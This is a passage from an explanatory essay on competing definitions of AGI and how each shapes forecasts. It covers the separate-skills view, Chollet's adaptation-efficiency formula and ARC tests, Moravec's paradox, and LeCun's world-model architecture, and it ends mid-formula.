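In AI, the best-known statement of the view is *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many simple processes, none of them intelligent. In his example of a child building a tower of blocks, one process finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it on top, and each of these relies on simpler processes. He thought intelligence came from the great variety of such processes and that no single principle would explain it.

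In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to the future of the AI industry. He expected developers to produce a growing range of AI services, each for a limited task, including developing further services. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" could cover all human work without any one system being an AGI. A forecaster who accepts this view might never see AGI arrive on a particular date, only a rising share of tasks that some service can do. So far, developers have moved the other way in one respect, toward single large models that do many jobs.

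In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether intelligence is a collection of separate abilities. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might be enough to build a general intelligence, so one small project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought a mind consisted of many tools and a great deal of knowledge, which people would have to accumulate piece by piece. He compared this to economic growth, where most innovations are small and no firm makes them all. He also thought humans outdid chimpanzees largely because they could pass on what they learned. When a program learned Go from scratch in 2017, Yudkowsky saw it as support for his view, but Hanson replied that success at one board game was little evidence of how many tools a general intelligence would need.

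Hanson also based a forecast on his view. He asked experienced AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfields had covered in the past 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10%. At a constant pace, the full distance would take between 20 / 0.10 = 200 years and 20 / 0.05 = 400 years.

The estimate has held up poorly because it assumed that subfields would continue to progress at their old speeds. Instead, methods that worked in one subfield soon worked in others, and language models advanced several at once. This partly supports Yudkowsky's view, since the learning method is simple compared with what it produces. Hanson can point to the huge quantity of human knowledge in the training data, and to years of improvements by a large industry in which several leading companies are close together. The failure of his dates is mainly evidence against a constant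 pace of progress, which someone can reject while still believing that intelligence consists of many tools.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to define AGI in terms of separate abilities. Its 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from CHC theory, which almost all major individually administered intelligence tests already followed. An AI is scored on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

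| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a set of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
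| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a pictured maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

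The tasks come from tests designed for people, supplemented by existing AI benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues specify what a system must be able to do and leave the grading to human judges, who can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model for a specific test, but two careful judges could give the same model different scores.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier, a gain of about 12 points a year. Hanson's researchers had reported the equivalent of a quarter to half a point a year. The two measures are too different for an exact comparison, but differences in measurement can't easily explain a factor of 25 or more.

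The results are an example of a jagged profile, in which the same system is very strong in some abilities and very weak in others. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Profiles also differ between models. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive domains, models with similar overall scores had visibly different strengths across seven categories.

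Jaggedness can be hard for users to notice because developers use a model's strong abilities to compensate for its weak ones. A model that can't store memories can reread a very long record of earlier work each time, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that mistaking them for real breadth leads to wrong estimates of when AGI will arrive. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

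As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added any model newer than GPT-5 to their project's page, so later systems have no official score. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 running inside agent software to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory. Its score would depend a good deal on whether such software should earn points for memory or count as another contortion.

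### How the averaging rule changes the distance left

Adding up ten abilities lets a strength cancel a weakness. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a system could reach 90% while scoring zero for long-term memory storage, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes how the abilities combine. He uses the generalised mean, in which each score *s* runs from 0 to 1 and an exponent *p* sets how much a strong ability can make up for a weak one:

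Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean. Lowering *p* moves the result closer to the lowest score.

Imagine a system with nine abilities at 90% and one at 1%. Its developer can add nine points either to the weak ability or to one of the strong ones:

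| Rule | Score at the start | Weak ability raised to 10% | One strong ability raised to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 57% | 72% | 58% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 9% | 50% | 9% |

Both improvements raise the ordinary average by the same amount. But improving the strong ability barely raises the harmonic mean, while improving the weak one moves it nearly half the distance to AGI.

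Fourati's own measure averages Mₚ over all exponents from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average and 24% on his measure, while GPT-4 scores 27% and 7%. He used a version of the scores in which GPT-5 had 58% instead of 57%. Both measures use the same ability scores, but if each kept rising at its pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ordinary average would reach 100% in late 2028 and Fourati's measure in mid-2036.

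The 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one in a million. If he had counted GPT-5's missing memory as 1%, which would be hard to tell apart from zero in a test, the final score would have been about 36%. He supports his measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But percentages on unrelated scales can easily be similar by chance.

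His general point holds despite these problems. He considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. The ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Which average better describes the progress depends on what people want the system for. Someone who wants a proof checked loses little if the system forgets it the next day, but an employer who wants to replace an employee needs all the relevant abilities in one system. Process overlap theory suggests that strength in one area won't make up for failure in another.

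### Dating the gaps one by one

A forecaster who holds the separate-skills view can estimate how long each missing ability will take. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) did this for the seven abilities in which GPT-5 lost most of its points. (Khoja also co-authored the definition.) They sorted the necessary advances into ordinary research and engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and shifts as large as the one that produced language models.

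They concluded that ordinary work would probably close six of the seven gaps. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025. At that rate, models would reach the human average of 88.9% in about ten more months. They were optimistic about hallucinations, which are invented facts stated as true, because Anthropic's models already did much better than OpenAI's. Memory storage was the exception, because both models scored zero, leaving no trend to extend. They thought it needed one breakthrough in continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release.

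Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These are fairly high probabilities for a requirement with so many parts. If the seven gaps closed independently of one another, a 50% chance of closing them all would require about a 91% chance for each (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.5). But Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress in AI to improve many abilities together, so their optimism about the rate of progress comes partly from the general-ability view, even though their definition comes from the separate-skills view.

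### Whether a list of human abilities suits machines

CHC theory is based on differences between people, and the abilities of machines may not divide up in the same way. GPT-5 reads, writes and does arithmetic far faster than any person, but it gets only three points out of ten for speed because the other seven tests cover things like reaction times and drawing circles with a mouse. Passing those tests would add seven points, as many as GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 in reasoning, yet few people would say that it brought AGI equally close. CHC's list of abilities may also leave out those that all healthy adults share equally, since they don't show up in correlations between test scores.

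In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) concede that some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines and that machines may have processes people lack. Their list also has ten abilities, but different ones. Attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) are listed separately, while mathematics isn't. For each ability, Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and report the percentage of those adults it beats. They would also test the whole system with its built-in tools and consider only what it can do. A model that keeps good notes could therefore score well on memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues would be reluctant to allow.

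The weights are also debatable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality, also inspired by CHC theory, in which sensing and movement make up half the score. A system that did every kind of mental work perfectly but had no body or senses would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch, so under their measure the same system could lose points only for sight and hearing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests replacing the single scale with several dimensions of intelligence, in which people, animals and machines can occupy different regions.

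The list of human abilities is easier to defend as a definition of AGI than as a theory of how machines work. If AGI means matching people, then people's abilities are the obvious things to test, however a machine achieves them. Aguilera Briones recognises that fixing the list in advance also prevents a developer from choosing the abilities on which its product does best. But he adds that such a list measures how many areas a system covers and doesn't require it to transfer what it knows to new conditions. A company could in principle prepare a model for each of the ten abilities separately and reach 100% with a system that would be slow to learn an eleventh ability.

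## The view that intelligence is efficient learning of new tasks

Under François Chollet's definition, a system that masters ten abilities and then struggles to learn an eleventh has very little intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is no evidence of intelligence because developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by building in knowledge of the task or giving the system enormous amounts of practice. Either method improves the system's performance on that task without making it any better at learning others.

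Chess is his main example. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell noted that chess involves planning, evaluation, search and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a machine would have to use all of these to play well, as people do. But Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, needed only search and built-in chess knowledge, and researchers learned almost nothing from it about human thought. Neither the program nor the expertise behind it was useful for anything except similar board games.

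Skill at chess is a good sign of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have learned it, using an ability that could have gone into many other skills. A machine can play well without having that general ability. Chollet uses this difference to answer the complaint that sceptics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something. In his view, the engineers supplied the intelligence, and their program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof, because it only records the result of their thinking.

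The argument can also apply to programs that learn from data. A program could store every situation it has encountered in a video game, along with a good response, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar old one. With unlimited play, it could master any video game. OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play, beat top human players in 2019. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

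Chollet's view has a precedent in John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and wanted machines to do tasks that nobody had prepared them for. Marvin Minsky wanted machines to do the tasks for which people need intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet illustrates the difference by comparing skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building the roads.

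### How new a task is, and to whom

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and Chollet divides it into levels. A noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because it never meets anything new. A system with local generalisation can handle new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the system's makers didn't foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation extends to new kinds of task that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, had it, and he put deep learning at the local level.

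A situation can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ puzzle and writes the method into a program. The program generalises by a system-centred standard, because every puzzle it receives is new to it, but not by a developer-aware standard, because the engineer had already worked out the solution. The developer-aware standard requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered, which is why ARC keeps some of its puzzles secret. People meet the equivalent standard, since they cope with situations that no one faced during human evolution.

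### The formula

Chollet distinguishes a learner from the fixed procedure it produces for doing a task. The learner produces this procedure by going through a curriculum, a sequence of situations with feedback. He attributes skill to the procedure and intelligence to the learner.

To put numbers on this, he uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. H(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is already available. For each task, someone sets a skill threshold, θ, and S is the shortest program that reaches it. Three quantities follow:

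- **Priors (P)** are the share of S that the learner has from the start: (H(S) − H(S | learner at the start)) / H(S).
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information, new to the learner, that it receives during the curriculum, added up step by step and divided by H(S). If a slow learner fails to absorb something, it counts again when the learner next receives it.
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the share of S that is still missing when one has both the learner's starting knowledge and the shortest program that does perfectly in training: H(S | training program, learner at the start) / H(S).

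The last of these is the least intuitive. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Its program is longer than it needs to be to fit the training data, but it is better prepared for new points.

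The complete formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The average covers the scope, meaning all the tasks that count. ω is the value someone places on reaching the threshold in each task, and p(C) is the probability of a particular curriculum. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the learner to the threshold, so a learner that reaches it half the time loses about half its score. Chollet admits that the choice of scope and values is subjective. He chose tasks within human experience and rejected attempts, such as Legg and Hutter's, to measure every kind of intelligence on one absolute scale.

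As a simplified example, suppose the shortest program for playing a new card game well is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge. The fast one needs another 800 bits to play well. The slow one fails to absorb much of what it receives, so it needs another 3,800. A third system needs no practice because its developer has already built in the whole solution. Let ω, θ and the probability of success all be 1.

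| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 4.0 = 0.125 |
| Ready-made program | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 1.0 = 0 |

All three play equally well, but the fast learner scores four times as high as the slow one. The ready-made program scores zero because it has nothing left to learn.

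### Core knowledge and the finish line

Comparing a person with a machine requires some idea of what the person starts with. Chollet relies on the theory of core knowledge, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, according to which people are born with a few basic assumptions about the world. They expect objects to hold together, to keep existing and to affect one another only by contact. They expect some objects to be agents that pursue goals. They also have a sense of small numbers and of simple geometry, such as distance and being inside or outside something.

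Chollet thinks these assumptions are why people learn so quickly, since no learner can get anything from data without assuming something about it. Measuring all of a system's priors would be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar ones. A fair test would then require only core knowledge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that questions in English would disadvantage people who don't know the language and any AI that hadn't trained on large amounts of text. Chollet also excludes arrows, because people have to learn what they mean. He acknowledges that psychologists haven't settled exactly what is inborn.

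ARC Prize bases its criterion for AGI on this definition: a system must be able to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A machine that could do every job existing today would not qualify if it needed years of retraining for each new one. Nor would a machine need to know any profession in advance, as long as it could learn any of them as quickly as a human trainee. ARC Prize therefore rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It considers such automation a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence.

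Some people would say that this view puts the bar in the wrong place. If a system already does most of what educated adults are paid to do, it seems odd to withhold the name AGI because it is slow at unfamiliar puzzles. Aguilera Briones takes this objection seriously, but treats it as an argument for choosing a different definition.

### Quantities that nobody can compute

The formula is less exact than it looks. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that H is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work out the length of the shortest program for every string, or even come within a fixed distance of it. H also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters H by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but the constant matters a great deal inside a fraction. For example, a task with a generalisation difficulty of 1/100, nearly the lowest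 possible, has a difficulty of 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, nearly the highest possible, in a language where every program has to begin with a million-bit preamble.

Sticking to one simple language would solve the second problem but not the first. Gurevich doesn't think these problems ruin Chollet's approach, because the mathematics can serve as inspiration even if nobody calculates with it. Chollet wanted a computable approximation, and planned to estimate the difficulty of puzzles from how well people did on them. Still, nobody can use the formula to calculate how far GPT-6 Astra is from a human. The formula is useful for clear cases like the card game, and for identifying what a test should control. For closer comparisons, researchers have to count something simpler, such as examples or moves.

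### Pretraining as experience or as evolution

Chollet's paper doesn't settle whether a language model's pretraining counts as experience. Astra can learn an unfamiliar ARC game in fewer moves than a typical person, but only after pretraining on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If that pretraining counts as experience, Astra is an extremely inefficient learner. If it is more like evolution, which gave people the abilities they are born with, then only what happens during the game counts, and Astra is at least as efficient as people at this kind of game.

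Although the formula adds priors and experience, the result depends on which of them includes pretraining. Priors can't exceed 1, since a system can't start with more than the whole solution, but experience has no upper limit. Information that a model had to receive ten times would count up to ten times as experience, but only once as a prior. The generalisation difficulty also changes, because a system that starts out knowing more has less left to work out.

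Chollet gave a reason to doubt the comparison with evolution. Natural selection adds information to genes very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. People therefore can't inherit much knowledge specific to human life, and they share most of their core knowledge with other primates. Pretraining text, by contrast, is full of solutions to specifically human problems. In his 2019 guidelines, Chollet advised against giving a core-knowledge test to any system with more extensive priors. Read strictly, this would exclude every language model.

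At least one researcher, Vakde, thinks language models and systems with large amounts of artificial training data shouldn't count, and so considers the test still unsolved as a measure of data efficiency. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small model from scratch on only ARC puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. ARC Prize tests language models anyway, using games that require only core knowledge. This is reasonable up to a point, since knowing a lot of French history doesn't help with a game about coloured blocks, and the formula hardly penalises irrelevant knowledge. But models may also learn general methods of solving puzzles from their training, and it is hard to know how much these contribute.

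Whether to count pretraining as part of a model's learning probably depends on what the forecast is for. An employer who uses a finished model doesn't have to repeat its pretraining, and mainly wants to know how fast it will learn the job. Someone who wants to know whether developers have found a learning method as good as the brain's has to count pretraining too.

### When inefficient learning is good enough

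A developer could also agree that its models learn inefficiently but think this doesn't matter much. A model can learn a job once and then run as a million copies, while each person has to learn it separately. Even if the model needed a thousand times as much practice as a person, the practice per copy would be a thousandth of what a person needs. Practice may also be cheap when a computer can simulate the task, as with Dota 2.

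Chollet replies that the industry is trying to prepare its systems for every situation so that they never need intelligence, and that this can't work because the world keeps changing. His reply is strongest where examples are rare or expensive, as with a new disease or a company's first year in an unfamiliar market. It is weaker for the large amount of work that varies little between workplaces. A system that learns inefficiently could transform that part of the economy without meeting his definition of AGI.

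The formula ignores how much computation a system uses. A system that found the right rule from three examples after an enormous search would score as well as one that needed very little computation. Chollet left this out deliberately, and mentioned computation, time, energy and risk as other things that people might want a learner to minimise. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ARC tests now treat cost as part of the result, so a high score from massive computation isn't enough to show human-like intelligence. This makes the tests a better guide to practical usefulness, but it also adds a requirement that the 2019 definition doesn't contain. The same survey found that the cost per puzzle on the first ARC test fell from about $4,500 to $12 in a year, largely because newer systems tried fewer solutions in parallel.

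### Whether puzzles can stand for everything new

Aguilera Briones considers the sharpest criticism of this approach to be that its tests may measure only an aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must have a real gap in its abilities. But this doesn't establish what passing means. Chollet similarly wrote, in a post reproduced by Willison, that failing the first ARC test showed an almost complete inability to adapt to the unfamiliar, whereas passing it showed some ability to adapt but revealed little about how close a system was to human intelligence.

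He had also conceded in 2019 that nobody had shown whether ARC scores predict success at anything else. He called his hopes for the test highly speculative and said they might be as wrong as Newell's hopes for chess. Marcus suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and do best where a computer can check the answers. ARC Prize accepts that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

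This criticism applies mainly to the tests, since the definition can cover every task a person might learn. It still matters to forecasters, because nobody can list all those tasks or sample them fairly. Anyone estimating how close AGI is has to rely on a narrower test and judge how much of the range of unfamiliar tasks it covers.

When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his opinion of the definition, Valiant replied that he didn't know what real-world phenomenon it corresponded to, since people use the word "intelligence" so broadly. Gurevich thinks efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but probably not the whole of it, and reports that others think the definition leaves out creativity. A scientist who learns new techniques slowly but has original ideas would be a difficult case for it. Chollet defends the definition only as one that would direct research toward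 systems that adapt, and never claimed it was the one true definition.

### What counts as progress, and how soon

On this view, AI makes progress when it reaches a given level of skill with less practice, or handles tasks less like those its developers prepared it for. Chollet suggested training a system on one game and then measuring how much experience it needs to learn secret variants of that game. A strong human player of Dota 2 can usually play well with a new character on the first try.

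High scores on familiar tasks add almost nothing to intelligence on this view, because the formula multiplies skill by generalisation difficulty. If the developers have already covered a task, its difficulty is close to zero, and so is its contribution, whether the system scores 50% or 100%. A record on the Epoch Capabilities Index could come from better learning or from broader preparation, and someone who holds the adaptation view would want to know which. In a talk titled *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization", at a time when the index was rising quickly. Both could be true, since much of the rise didn't come from pretraining. Conversely, Vahdati and colleagues describe a model with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that solved 45% of the first ARC test. It would be useless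 for office work, but on this view it is an important result.

The adaptation view is compatible with either a sudden advance or a long wait. If efficient learning depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the date of AGI is as hard to predict as it is for Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm, and slow progress would be a poor guide to it. On the first ARC test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. At that rate, models would have reached 75% in about 2080, but OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and said that people would need to update all their intuitions about what AI can do.

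Pixel Magazine reported that Astra's results led him to move his AGI forecast earlier. ARC Prize kept the same definition of AGI. Another forecaster could accept that definition and those results but still expect a long wait, if they think learning in open-ended situations requires another new idea. ARC Prize is still working out how to test for open-ended innovation, so that forecaster has no trend in scores to extrapolate.

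## The view that intelligence rests on perceiving and acting in the physical world

Chollet treats core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects keep existing when they are out of sight, as a small base for learning everything else. The physical-world view holds that this kind of knowledge makes up most of intelligence, and that it seems simple only because people use it without noticing. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known argument for this in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is called Moravec's paradox.

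Moravec explained it by evolution. Natural selection has had about a billion years to improve the parts of animal brains that handle sensing and movement, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and believed it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how difficult it is, while algebra feels hard because human brains have had little time to evolve for it.

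Moravec was optimistic about timelines despite the paradox. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get access to faster computers. He estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines to reach this in the 2020s. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, puts the brain at 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, similar to an Nvidia H100 chip. The hardware therefore arrived roughly when Moravec expected, although an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars and may not count as cheap. Robots with human-level abilities did not arrive with it, so computing power can't have been the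 only obstacle.

### Brooks's robots without representations

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based a research programme on the same evolutionary history. Most robots of the time used their sensors to build an internal description of the room, planned a route through it and then moved. Brooks built his robots in layers that each connected sensing directly to action, without an internal description. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it toward distant places. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks reported that these robots operated unsupervised in ordinary offices.

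Brooks thought that language and reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could move about and react, because evolution took far longer to produce insects than to get from apes to humans. AI has developed in nearly the opposite order. Language models can now write software and prove theorems, although they did not first learn to move about and react in the physical world.

Two early replies to Brooks have held up well. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without reasoning, but argued that it can do only so much without concepts. A creature that only reacts to what it senses can't, for example, leave early because the shop closes at six. Oren Etzioni, in *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. He proposed using operating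 systems and databases instead, partly because experiments there are much cheaper. Today's AI agents, which run programs and edit files, are much closer to Etzioni's proposal than to Brooks's robots.

### Whether the paradox is a law

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, with ratings of how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them, and rarely discuss those that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script.

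A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy and hard for people and for machines. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is then zero. If researchers overlook 90 of the tasks that are easy for both and 90 of those that are hard for both, the correlation among the remaining 220 is:

(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) = −0.82

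The paradox would look almost like a law of nature, even though it came entirely from the choice of tasks. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly concludes that difficulty for humans and difficulty for machines are poorly aligned rather than opposite.

This is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict how hard a new task will be. It matters less for working out what remains to be built, because a definition of AGI already specifies the tasks. If the definition includes repairing a sink, it makes no difference how many trivial tasks the researchers left out of their sample.

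Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning rapidly improved object recognition around 2012. Most of the ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book was published, but they needed faster chips. The example counts against treating the paradox as a law, though it fits Moravec's other claim, that progress follows hardware. Narayanan further argues that reasoning isn't easy for AI outside closed domains such as chess. That argument now looks weaker, because the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 solved open problems in black-hole physics. He may still be right about fields like law, where a machine can't get quick and accurate feedback on millions of attempts.

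### Evolution and the supply of data

Erdil keeps Moravec's evolutionary explanation but argues that evolution produced a brain that is very good at learning certain tasks, which each person still has to learn. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, whereas Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes. Genes therefore can't contain what an adult knows about seeing or walking. They can specify only the brain's layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts.

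A skill can be old without being highly optimised. Basic communication is old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that an animal gains little from communicating well when others of its species communicate badly, so there was little pressure to improve. Sight and movement, by contrast, were both old and extremely valuable.

Erdil also has an explanation for why the paradox is surprising. Heavy selection for an ability leaves people with similar levels of it, and people tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are above everyone else. Picking up an egg without breaking it seems easy because nearly everyone can do it, while mathematics seems hard because a few mathematicians are many times as productive as their colleagues. Erdil infers that AI will tend to automate a task sooner if equally trained people vary more in their ability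 to do it. In December 2024, he expected AI to automate mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons, though he called this picture speculative. The next two years largely went as he expected.

The other half of his account is data. AI learns less efficiently than the brain, but can compensate where it has far more examples than a person could see in a lifetime. Records of robots' movements are much scarcer than text. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) pooled 23 public collections of robot data for a total of 6,692 hours of recorded actions, about as many hours as a person is awake in 14 months.

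The two causes affect a forecast differently. Companies can fix a shortage of data by paying for more. But if evolution found much better learning methods for movement, more data may be a very expensive substitute for those methods.

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, suggests that machines often overtake people by doing a task differently. In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, Newman (2025) compares multiplication with chess. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, because the task suits chips and not brains. Chess suits brains better, so IBM needed 480 custom chips to beat Kasparov narrowly in 1997. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, he adds that the brain's design probably reflects hundreds of millions of choices that evolution has tested, while AI designs reflect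 far fewer. He thinks the quantity of computation and data might make up some of the difference. On this account, machines could lack a physical skill for decades and then gain it quickly once someone finds a method that suits them, as happened with vision.

### LeCun's proposed architecture

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the most detailed proposal for an AI that learns from the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary from Meta AI, where he was then chief AI scientist, compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with automated systems, which need millions of examples and practice runs and still drive less reliably. LeCun attributes the difference to the teenager already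 having a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including after the driver acts. Such a model lets someone who has never driven on snow foresee that the car could skid.

His design has six modules. Imagine it controlling a car that is approaching a junction:

- Perception estimates the present situation from the sensors, for example that the road is wet and another car is coming.
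- The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts what would follow from each possible action. It has to represent several futures, since the other car may or may not stop.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions, such as braking now or driving on.
- The cost module gives each predicted future a number for how bad it would be. Designers fix one part of it, which covers things like damage and wasted energy. The other part, the critic, learns to predict costs that will come later.
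- Short-term memory stores the present and predicted situations with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task.

The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, the car carries out the first action, and the process starts again. All the modules are differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, and then improve the action step by step. A language model has no separate parts for these jobs, so any predicting and weighing it does happens while it produces text.

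The proposal was far from finished. Meta AI acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to train the critic or the configurator, or exactly how to use the memory. Most experimental work since then has been on the world model.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A world model could learn by predicting the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel. Much of that effort would go to details that are unpredictable and unimportant, such as the position of every leaf on a roadside tree. Pixel prediction also works poorly when several futures are possible. If a ball might bounce left or right, the safest guess for each pixel is an average of the two outcomes, so the predicted frame shows a blur in both places instead of a ball.

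LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Take *x* as one segment of a video and *y* as the next. An encoder turns each segment into a representation, a list of numbers that describes it more abstractly. A predictor then tries to get from one to the other:

error = distance between predictor(sₓ, z) and s_y

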